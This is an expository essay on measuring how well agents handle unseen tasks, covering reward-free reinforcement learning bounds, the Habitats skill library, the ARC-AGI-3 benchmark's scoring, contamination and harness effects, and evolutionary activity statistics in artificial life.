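Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that exploring before any reward is given can work very well or fail completely. If both the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear functions of the features, the agent needs on the order of *d*³*H*⁶/*ε*² episodes, regardless of the number of states. In such environments, preparing for every reward may be no harder than learning one, according to *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022).

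Reward-free exploration can fail under a weaker assumption, that the features are only good enough to express the value of each action under the best policy. Wang and colleagues prove that it can then require on the order of 2ᴴ episodes, even when nothing in the environment is random. Their example is a branching maze with two turns at every junction. Near the bottom, one turn among 2ᴴ/4 leads to a special junction, where one of two actions leads to the prize. With 30 levels, there are about 270 million such turns, and the agent can't tell from the features which one is right. Once it receives the reward function, it can work out how to reach the special junction but not what to do there, so it has to guess unless it came across the junction while exploring. An agent that receives rewards as it explores can solve such a maze in a number of episodes that grows only as a power of *H*.

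Zhang, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, object that this lower bound covers such a broad class of environments that it reveals little about better-behaved ones. Their algorithm assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted mixture of *d* known components, and needs on the order of *H*⁵*d*²/*ε*² episodes for any reward function, linear or not. Their objection is fair, but designers can still learn from the maze that features describing how the environment changes can prepare an agent for later tasks, while features that only help to rank actions may not.

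### From fine-tuning to zero-shot tests

Engineers who train neural networks usually have no such guarantee and rely on benchmarks. In 2021 Laskin and colleagues published the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which had four tasks for each of three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm. The agent first explored without task rewards, guided by an intrinsic motivation, and then had a limited period of fine-tuning with the reward for one task. None of the eight methods that Laskin and colleagues compared solved the benchmark. The twelve tasks were public, so developers could know them in advance even though the agent did not know them during pretraining.

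Researchers still work this way. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) tests a new exploration method in small simulated rooms against several older ones and an agent with no pretraining. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) uses procedurally generated grid worlds and tests separately how well the pretrained agent explores, how well it adapts from a little experience, and whether it gains from longer fine-tuning. It also acknowledges that the designers' choice of what can count as a goal builds in a view of which behaviours are worth mastering.

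Fine-tuning makes the result ambiguous, because the final score combines what the agent knew beforehand with how quickly it learned from the new reward. Zero-shot reinforcement learning removes this ambiguity. As *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, evaluators test the agent immediately after pretraining, without fine-tuning it or letting it plan by searching through a model of the environment.

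Many of these agents rely on the successor measure, which *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the expected number of future visits to each set of states under a given policy, with later visits counting for less. Suppose a policy leads to 3 discounted visits to the sink and 1 to the fridge. If each visit to the sink earns a reward of 1 and each visit to the fridge earns 0.5, the policy is worth 3.5. If the rewards change, the agent can compute the policy's new value from the same visit counts.

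A behavioural foundation model stores such counts for a whole family of policies, compressed into learned features. Given a reward, the model approximates it as a weighted sum of these features, usually by least squares, and uses the weights to select a policy. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that least squares minimizes the error over all states, so it can fit a reward well overall but badly in the few states where the reward is high. The model may then select a poor policy.

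It is not yet clear how complex these models need to be. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a network trained only to predict a compressed version of the next state is competitive with more complex methods, as long as an extra constraint keeps its features from becoming nearly identical.

Papers on zero-shot learning often describe the aim as solving "any" task in an environment. Jin and colleagues' theorem guarantees this, given a known amount of exploration. For behavioural foundation models it is still an aim, and the evidence is scores on whichever tasks the researchers tried. An agent may fail without warning when given a reward that its learned features cannot express.

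### Habitats and its library of skills

An agent can also prepare for unknown tasks by practising many invented ones. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) of Google DeepMind had a language model write reward functions as short programs, and trained a separate policy on each. They ran the system in a card-playing sandbox and on three simulated bodies.

In each generation, Habitats tests every policy under every reward and records the scores in what Bolouri and colleagues call a cross-fitness matrix, where *F*[*i*, *j*] is the score of policy *i* under reward *j*. Entries on the diagonal show how well each policy does on the reward it was trained on, and the others show how well it does on rewards it wasn't trained on. Since the rewards use different scales, Habitats rescales each column to run from 0 to 1. A reward and its policy survive only if the policy scores higher on that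 reward than every other policy and a random one. In one run, a policy trained on a reward named "The Composite Arithmetic Solver" displaced four specialists, including one for sorting. The language model, in the role of Planner, then uses the matrix to suggest new kinds of reward, and a Mutator writes the code.

The matrix also yields a measure of diversity, the average cosine distance between its rows. This is 0 when all the policies have the same profile of strengths and 1 when their strengths do not overlap. Averaged over the four environments, Habitats ended at 0.38. Direct Mutation, a version without the Planner, reached 0.22, and Independent Generation, which wrote each reward without building on earlier ones, reached 0.16. But each version measured diversity against rewards it had written itself, and Bolouri and colleagues accept that the figures describe diversity within each population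 and are not on a common scale.

They therefore added an external test in the card sandbox. Before evolution, they chose ten tasks, such as sorting cards, matching triplets and reaching a target sum, and kept them out of the prompts, the training and the selection of survivors. Afterwards, they drew 15 surviving policies at random from each version and froze them. For each task, a new controller learned which of the 15 should act at each step. Its opponent, Scratch, was an ordinary policy trained on that task alone for 20,000 episodes. The win rate counts a tie as half a win, so 50% means the two did equally well.

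| Episodes of training on the new task | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| 2,000 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| 5,000 | 46.7% | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| 10,000 | 61.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| 20,000 | 61.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |

With half of Scratch's training on the new task, the Habitats library did better than Scratch overall, although after 1,000 episodes it had not won or tied any task. Many of its later points came from ties. At 10,000 episodes, Habitats and Scratch both earned exactly 10.00 on five of the ten tasks, Habitats won three, and its average return was lower on the other two. Its lead over Direct Mutation was 8.4 percentage points, less than the value of one task, in an experiment with three random seeds. At 5,000 episodes, Direct Mutation was slightly ahead. So the evidence that the Planner makes the skills more reusable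 is weak so far.

The comparison also leaves out the training needed to build the library, as Bolouri and colleagues state. Each of the 15 policies took 20,000 episodes to train, for a total of 300,000, not counting any that Habitats discarded. If the library saves 10,000 episodes per new task, it would take at least 30 tasks to make up for that training. The library could be worthwhile for a robot with a long working life, but not for the ten tasks in the test.

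The "unseen" tasks were also similar to some that the library already covered. Without being told the researchers' tasks, the language model in Habitats generated rewards for ascending order, for three matching cards and for a "sandwich" with equal outer cards, all of which closely resemble tasks on the researchers' list. It therefore succeeded in anticipating what people might ask for. But the model and the researchers probably drew on the same familiar card games, and the results might have been worse for a stranger request.

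### The average task and the worst task

A win rate averages over tasks, so it does not show how bad the losses were. After 10,000 episodes, the Independent Generation library had a win rate of 46.7%, close to parity, yet on matching triplets it earned 0.27 while Scratch earned 10.00.

If the evaluator had instead graded each library by its worst task, as a share of Scratch's return, Independent Generation would have scored 3%, Direct Mutation 76% and Habitats 78%. The order stays the same, but the gap between Habitats and Direct Mutation almost disappears and Independent Generation falls far behind. On this measure, building new rewards from old ones seems to matter a great deal and the Planner hardly at all, although a single task accounts for most of the difference.

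An average score indicates roughly how well the agent should do over many tasks drawn from the same mix. An owner needs to know this if the robot will do hundreds of small jobs and an occasional failure is tolerable. But the average depends on the mix, so an evaluator could raise it by adding five more sorting tasks, without any improvement in the agent.

A worst-task score supports the claim that the agent did at least this well on every task in the test, which is more useful when one bad failure would outweigh many successes. Repeating easy tasks cannot inflate it, but a single impossible task would give every agent the lowest mark. Evaluators can avoid this by scoring regret, the gap between what the agent earned and the most that any policy could have earned. Jin and colleagues' guarantee limits this gap. Outside small models, evaluators rarely know the best possible value, and the score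 of a trained policy used in its place may fall short of it. On the target-sum task, for instance, Scratch earned 8.36 and the Habitats library earned 10.00.

Designers can also account for the worst task during training. Chen and Zhang's algorithm keeps an optimistic and a cautious estimate of how well the agent will do on each reward, and trains the agent more on rewards where the two estimates are far apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimizing the largest regret to make agents less likely to pursue the wrong goal in new situations.

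The worst result in a test covers only the tasks somebody tried. A claim about every task needs something like the reward-free theorem, which requires a number of samples that scales with *S*²*A* and assumes that the environment stays the same. Even that theorem limits only the expected shortfall, averaged over many episodes, so a policy can satisfy it for every reward and still occasionally perform very badly.

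## Games whose rules and goals are hidden from players and developers

The REAL competition hid the goals from the robot while it learned, but the robot's programmers knew the table, the objects and the scoring formula. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that such knowledge can spoil a test. Developers can bring a program to almost any level of skill at a task they know about, either by writing their own understanding of the task into it or by supplying enough training data. A program that beats every human at chess may be unable to learn draughts, and its rating then mostly reflects its programmers' work.

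Chollet wanted to test for developer-aware generalization, a system's ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developer has met before. Suppose two kitchen robots each descale a kettle for the first time. One follows a descaling routine that an engineer wrote at the factory, and the other works out a method from the kettle, the vinegar and the label on the bottle. Only the second robot has handled a task its developer did not prepare it for. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to hide the task from the developers as well as the robots.

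Chollet also proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

### Earlier contests with unseen games

Stanford researchers launched a General Game Playing competition in 2005. Shortly before each match, the programs received the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game in a formal logical language and had to work out how to play it well. The developers did not know which games would come up, but the programs never had to discover the rules or goals themselves.

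The 2019 Animal-AI Olympics came closer to hiding its tasks from developers. Its organizers published a simulated arena and its objects, such as walls, ramps and food, but kept 300 tests secret until the contest was over. The tests were based on experiments in animal cognition, and the goal was always to get the food.

In 2021, DeepMind trained agents in XLand on a vast number of automatically generated games in three-dimensional worlds, then tested them on handwritten games held out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. DeepMind's researchers designed both the training and the test, so the test games were not new to them, and each agent received its goal as an input.

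### How a secret test can wear out

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, publishes some tasks for practice and keeps others private for official scoring.

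By the end of 2025 the foundation believed that developers were overfitting both versions, meaning that models' scores overstated their general ability. ARC Prize (2025) reported evidence from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as arrays of whole numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours. Its reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. The pairing of numbers with colours is arbitrary, so the model must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training.

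This is convincing evidence that the format was familiar, but not that anyone had leaked private tasks, because ARC had published the practice tasks for people to train on. The foundation could not tell whether the exposure was deliberate, and was unsure how much it helped.

Developers can defeat a private test without seeing any of its tasks if those tasks resemble the published ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a simple method in which a model writes new tasks in the style of the published ones and tries to solve them. A program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of tasks, including some very similar to each private task, so the model will hardly need to adapt when it takes the test.

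The NVIDIA team that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest openly used a form of this method, combining synthetic tasks with further training during the test, and scored 24% on the private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next year's winner reached 91.25%. Better reasoning surely explains part of that rise, but the score alone doesn't show how much came from denser coverage of the task family.

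The foundation concluded that evaluators who want to measure generalization must make private tasks differ in kind from anything public.

### 135 games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, applies this lesson to 135 small computer games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals".

On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes do not help. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The player has to press keys to find out what they do, decide which patches of colour are objects, guess what counts as winning,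 and plan how to achieve it.

A model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply. The instructions do not name the benchmark, but a model that has seen the format in training may still recognise the benchmark.

The foundation published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, and reserves the last 55, the fully private set, for a contest in which programs run offline. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for each public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are also harder than the public ones and rely mostly on mechanics that the public games don't contain.

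The designers also made games that require no prior knowledge beyond core knowledge, a term from developmental psychology for basic expectations that people acquire very early. These cover objects that persist and collide, simple geometry such as inside and outside, everyday physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Because the games are newly invented, a model can't have read instructions for them, which avoids much of the difficulty that Physical Intelligence had in finding out how new its air-fryer task was.

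To check that two games differed, the designers compared the lengths of programs that solve them. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. For example, if each game had a 300-line solution, a joint solution of 300 lines or fewer would mean the games were too similar.

This test is ingenious but very lenient. A program that solves both games must be at least as long as the shortest program for each game. If the separate solutions are already as short as possible, the test can reject the pair only when both have the same length and the second game needs no extra code. It can't reject a pair with solutions of 400 and 200 lines, because the joint program needs at least 400 lines and the limit is 300. Real solutions are somewhat longer than necessary, so the test may reject more pairs than this, but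 the games' variety comes mainly from the people who designed and reviewed them.

The designers also had to rule out success by luck, so they ran random players on each game for up to a million steps and required that these players beat no level after the tutorial.

### One level through the formula

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. If *h* is the baseline for a level and *a* is the agent's number of actions, *ARC-AGI-3* defines the level score as

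*S* = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

and gives an uncompleted level 0. As printed, the equation allows a maximum of 1.15² = 1.3225, but the text of the paper gives the limit as 1.15, as does ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The difference affects only agents that beat the baseline.

The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. It cannot exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to completed levels. For an agent that completes *k* of *n* levels,

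*E* = min[ (1 + … + *k*) / (1 + … + *n*), (1·*S*₁ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + … + *n*) ]

and the final result is the average of *E* over all the games.

One of the public games, vc33, has seven levels, and its sixth takes people about 50 actions. Suppose an agent needs 80. Its level score is (50/80)², or 0.39. Level 6 has a weight of 6 out of a total of 28, so it adds 0.39 × 6/28, about 0.08, to the score for the game. If the agent matched the baseline on the first five levels and failed the seventh, its score for the game would be (15 + 6 × 0.39)/28, or 0.62. A player who completes only the first six levels can score at most 21/28, or 0.75.

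Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to agent actions heavily penalizes trial and error. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 0.25 for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 0.01. Thinking doesn't lower the score, because only actions that reach the game are counted. The score therefore measures how much experience an agent needs, as Chollet's definition requires, and the foundation reports the price of each run separately.

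To save money, the foundation stops an agent that uses five times the baseline on a level. This barely changes the score for that level, since finishing at that pace earns only 0.04, and the foundation therefore calls the effect on scores negligible. But players must complete the levels in order, so an agent stopped on level 2 of a six-level game also loses the chance to play levels 3 to 6, which carry 18/21 of the weight. An agent that starts slowly but would have played the rest efficiently therefore gets almost the same score as one that never understood the game.

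### What it means that humans score 100%

ARC Prize summed up the launch results as 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI, but the two figures measure different things. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them completed each game that entered the benchmark. The 100% therefore means that some people can solve each game on a first attempt, not that a typical person would score 100%.

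The same release lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) ended with every level complete. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games under the official formula. The private games are harder for people too. The gap between people and models in March was still very large, but about half as wide as the headline implied.

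The baseline *h* is more demanding than an average person's performance. For each level, the foundation sets *h* to the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so on late levels the baseline comes from the more successful players. Until April 2026 the foundation used the second-best player's count, but it found that a lucky early choice could set a standard that good play could not reach.

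### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

The foundation had tried out a few games in a 30-day contest in summer 2025. The winning program, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% by training a small neural network during play to predict which actions would change the image. REAL-X's curious explorer chose its pushes by almost the same method. This method finds actions that have an effect, but it still relies on chance to find a winning combination. The runner-up also relied on broad search.

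At the launch in March 2026, general-purpose language models did far worse. On the semi-private games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%. The next models hardly improved. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

Scores began to climb in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same semi-private games. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness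 is a minimal interface, the same for every company, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features built by the model's developer.

With the provider's harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to win.

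In December, Faisal reported the latest results, including the first perfect score.

| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The offline contest on the fully private games tests something different, because entrants build systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3 without knowing the games. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard using an openly available language model and a single graphics card for nine hours. The system tries short batches of actions to test a guess about the rules, then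 writes the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and any reusable scripts to files. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than any one component. Such scores therefore partly reflect the developers' intelligence, even though the games were secret.

### What the harness gap says about the test

OpenAI found out how much the harness mattered when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 frames. Level 6 of vc33 takes people about 50 actions, so a model that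 needed as many would have lost its record of the start of the level before reaching the end.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that retains the reasoning and one that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes). The Decoder compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but that comparison is unreliable because Opus 5's score appears to come from the harder semi-private games.

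For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the provider's harness, Astra solved nearly everything even with reasoning effort set to none, so the 62.7% does not show that it was unable to work out the rest of what the games required. Much of the Standard score reflects how well a model chooses what to write down for a later turn, when it will have forgotten everything else. ARC Prize defends this demand as fair because it believes a future general intelligence should be able to cope with such an interface, and because testing all models under the same conditions makes them easier to compare.

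Both points have some force, but the human testers remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next, even without a scratch pad. The provider's harness is closer to their situation and to how customers use the model. Its disadvantage is that the model carries forward reasoning that the evaluator can't read.

The gap is also a reason to be careful in interpreting low scores. The harness probably caused some of the failure in March, when frontier models could easily have seemed unable to learn unfamiliar games. To find out whether an agent is incapable of something, an evaluator has to try more than one harness, including the best available.

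A harness can also raise a score by supplying human insight. The foundation demonstrated the extreme case with a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recordings of people playing them. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0.0% on bp35. These results show that the model could read the frames and play well once it had a suitable strategy, but that such a strategy does not reliably carry over to other games.

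In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. If the score on a game was below 80, they ran it again at higher effort and kept the better result, so 95.35% is not a first-attempt score. Success on public games also may not carry over to hidden ones. According to ARC Prize (2026), a leading entrant in the offline contest found that checks on public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard.

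The Decoder quotes Chollet's rule on which harnesses are acceptable. Official tests may not use software made for the benchmark or software that contains knowledge of its format. They may use general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, if the report states the settings and the cost. The rule is sensible and fairly easy to enforce because the foundation can inspect a harness, though it can't inspect a company's training data in the same way.

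### What near-saturation shows

ARC Prize considers Astra a step change in what frontier models can do and "meaningful progress towards generalization". The model learned unfamiliar rules, found the goals without being given them, and did both with less experience than people needed. The foundation maintained its position from the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove that anyone had built artificial general intelligence. The games have a narrow format, behave the same way every time and have fixed goals, so they do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

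How far Astra's score shows developer-aware generalization depends on what OpenAI's developers knew. No reports indicate that they had the semi-private games in advance, but they knew the format, and OpenAI staff had studied an earlier model's play on the public games that summer. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train on them, as the foundation believes happened with the earlier ARC tasks. The foundation's post on Astra does not discuss this possibility.

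Another weakness is that every test of a commercial model sends the semi-private games through the model developer's servers. The foundation acknowledges a small risk of leakage, and by September it had tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the set. Running Astra on the fully private games would be a more reliable check, but it would send those games through OpenAI's servers too.

However, a high score does not require leakage. Tufa Labs reached its 72.56% offline on the fully private games, which the foundation shares with only a few partners, and the contest's entrants had much less computing power than OpenAI. Together with Astra's consistency across settings, this makes it likely that the model learns most of these games as it plays. It is much less certain how different they were from the kinds of games it already knew.

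Even a perfect score leaves out much of what the owner of a kitchen robot needs to know. The designer of a game has settled its hidden goal, and the program can detect when a player reaches it, whereas a family may not agree on what a tidy kitchen looks like. Most of the games take a few minutes, so they test fast learning but not whether skills accumulate over a year. The score also counts every action equally, whether or not it is dangerous. The foundation argues that fewer actions mean less exposure to danger, which is more convincing in a game, where the player can restart the level, than in a kitchen.

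Secret games are expensive to replace. The foundation built 414 candidates and paid 486 people to make 2,893 attempts at them to arrive at 135 games. The semi-private set distinguished strong models from weak ones for about six months, but now barely does so when models use their providers' own harnesses. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release a successor in the first quarter of 2027, ARC-AGI-4, whose tasks will require an agent to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

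## Counting new and lasting components in artificial life

Researchers in artificial life study simulated populations that reproduce, mutate and die without any task. Unlike a game with a hidden goal, such a system has no wins or losses to score, so researchers ask whether it is still producing anything new.

Tierra, an early world of self-copying computer programs, evolved complex and varied inhabitants in its first generations, but after a while no further significant innovations appeared, as Taylor recalls in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*. Other simulations stalled too. Mutation makes every generation slightly different from the last, so to detect such stalls, researchers needed a measure that separates lasting innovations from short-lived changes.

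### Counting how long things last

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed measuring how long each innovation survives, using counts called evolutionary activity statistics. They reasoned that a useful innovation tends to persist because it helps whatever carries it, while a useless one usually disappears or survives by luck.

The evaluator first decides what to count as a component, such as a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species. Each component *i* gets a counter that goes up by 1 in every time step in which the component exists. The reading at time *t* is the component's activity, *a*ᵢ(*t*). Four statistics follow:

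diversity: *D*(*t*) = the number of components present

total activity: *A*(*t*) = the sum of *a*ᵢ(*t*) over all components

mean activity: *A*(*t*) / *D*(*t*)

new activity: (1 / *D*(*t*)) × the sum of those *a*ᵢ(*t*) that lie between *a*₀ and *a*₁

The window from *a*₀ to *a*₁ picks out components that have lasted long enough to suggest they are useful but are not yet long established. The 1998 paper also prints new activity as an integral that lacks a factor of *a*, but Bedau and colleagues computed it with the sum. Their formula does not reset the counter when a component dies out. Channon (2006), in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, sets the activity of an extinct component to zero, which the definition of diversity requires.

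Take a toy population with five components, V to Z, and a window from 3 to 4.

| Step | V | W | X | Y | Z | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – | – | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | – | 1 | – | – | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 7 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 3 | – | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
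| 6 | 6 | – | 4 | – | 2 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 1.33 |

Y lasts one step, so it adds to diversity once but never to new activity. V is in the window at steps 3 and 4, and X replaces it at step 5. If X had died out along with Y, new activity would have fallen to zero at step 5, even though V was still present and Z had just arrived.

### The neutral shadow

Some components last by luck. To measure this effect, Bedau and colleagues run a neutral shadow beside each simulation. Whenever an organism is born in the real run, the shadow copies a randomly chosen parent, with the same mutation rate. Whenever an organism dies, the shadow removes one at random. Births and deaths therefore match across the two runs, but a component's usefulness doesn't affect whether it survives in the shadow. The evaluator then subtracts the shadow's activity from that of the real run.

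The evaluator also uses the shadow to set the window. They plot how common each activity value is in the two runs, find the value where the curves cross, and put *a*₀ slightly below it and *a*₁ slightly above. In one run of Echo, John Holland's simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate, the curves crossed at 210,000 and the window ran from 170,000 to 250,000.

The subtraction matters, for example, when Echo runs with almost no mutation. One genotype fills the world and stays there, so mean activity rises by 1 at every step. The shadow's mean activity rises at the same rate, so the difference is zero. Without the subtraction, the rise would look like endless success.

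### Classes of dynamics and the test for unbounded evolution

Bedau and colleagues sorted long-term behaviour into three classes. Channon later divided the third class after finding that a simulation called Geb reached it in a different way.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none | bounded | zero | zero | Echo's shadows, and Echo with extreme mutation rates |
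| 2: bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3a: unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | families in the fossil record |
| 3b: unbounded | bounded | positive | unbounded | Geb |
| 3c: unbounded | unbounded | positive | unbounded | – |

A system passes the test for unbounded evolution if its new activity stays positive while its total activity grows without bound. Total activity is diversity multiplied by mean activity, so an increase in either can drive the growth.

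Bedau and colleagues use "without bound" more strictly than is usual in mathematics. They divide the highest value a statistic has reached by the time elapsed, and call the statistic unbounded if this ratio stays above zero in the limit, so the statistic must grow roughly in proportion to time. Diversity that grows with the logarithm of time counts as bounded, although it eventually exceeds any fixed level. Sigaud and colleagues would accept the same curve as evidence of open-endedness.

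In 1998 only the fossil record passed the test. Bedau and colleagues used two fossil datasets, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. Nobody can run a shadow of the Earth, so they assumed that a family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. They also acknowledged that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which can make diversity appear to grow. The biosphere is surely more inventive than Echo, but the filter applied to the fossil data was more lenient than the one applied to Echo.

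### Geb passes, and its author doubts the test

Geb is a 20-by-20 grid of squares where agents controlled by small neural networks turn, move, mate and kill. No formula assigns them fitness. As components, Channon counted only the parts of the genetic rules that the agents used to grow their networks. Because the world holds at most 400 agents, diversity could not grow for long, but mean activity kept rising and new activity stayed positive. Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test.

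Channon then found two weaknesses in the test. First, after millions of steps of random selection, the shadow population no longer resembles the real one, so it can't show how random selection would affect the real one. Second, a single component that never dies can make mean activity grow forever. If V in the toy population survives to step 100 while two newcomers have each lasted 2 steps, mean activity is about 35, but the median is 2.

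The revised test uses the median as well as the mean, and resets the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. A component gains a point if it survives to the next snapshot only in the real run, and loses one if it survives only in the shadow. Geb passed again in a typical run. Five of the 20 runs did not behave this way. In three the population nearly died out, and in two the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small world, a plausible but untested explanation.

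Researchers disagree about how easily uninteresting systems can pass the test. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley built toy models meant to pass, reported that they did, and called the success "underwhelming". Channon replies that they did not pass, since one had less new activity than its shadow and another had lower mean activity. Channon also cites later experiments in which Stout and Spector tried to get lifeless systems through the revised test and failed. They found that a system with simple fitness rules tends to lose persistence as it gains innovation. This makes the revised test look fairly robust, at least against simple tricks.

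### Four measures in place of one verdict

In *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues argue that sorting systems into open-ended and not open-ended has been largely unproductive. Their toolbox measures a system's potential for change, novelty, complexity and ecology, so researchers can see which of these a new setting improves.

It replaces the shadow with a persistence filter, which is easier to program. The evaluator labels every organism at some moment, lets offspring inherit the labels, and checks *t* generations later which labels survive. The evaluator then counts only the components that the ancestors of the surviving lineages had at the start. A small *t* removes harmful mutations, and a larger *t* also removes most harmless mutations that spread by chance. Without selection, however, a single ancestor typically takes about 2*N* generations to take over a population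 of *N* asexual organisms. Dolson and colleagues mostly set *t* to *N*, so some chance survivors get through.

Let *F* be the set of components that pass the filter now, *F*′ the set that passed at the previous check, and *S* everything that has ever passed before. Then

change = the number of components in *F* that are not in *F*′

novelty = the number of components in *F* that are not in *S*

complexity = the largest number of informative sites in any component in *F*

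ecology = −Σ *P*(*c*) log₂ *P*(*c*), where *P*(*c*) is the share of component *c*

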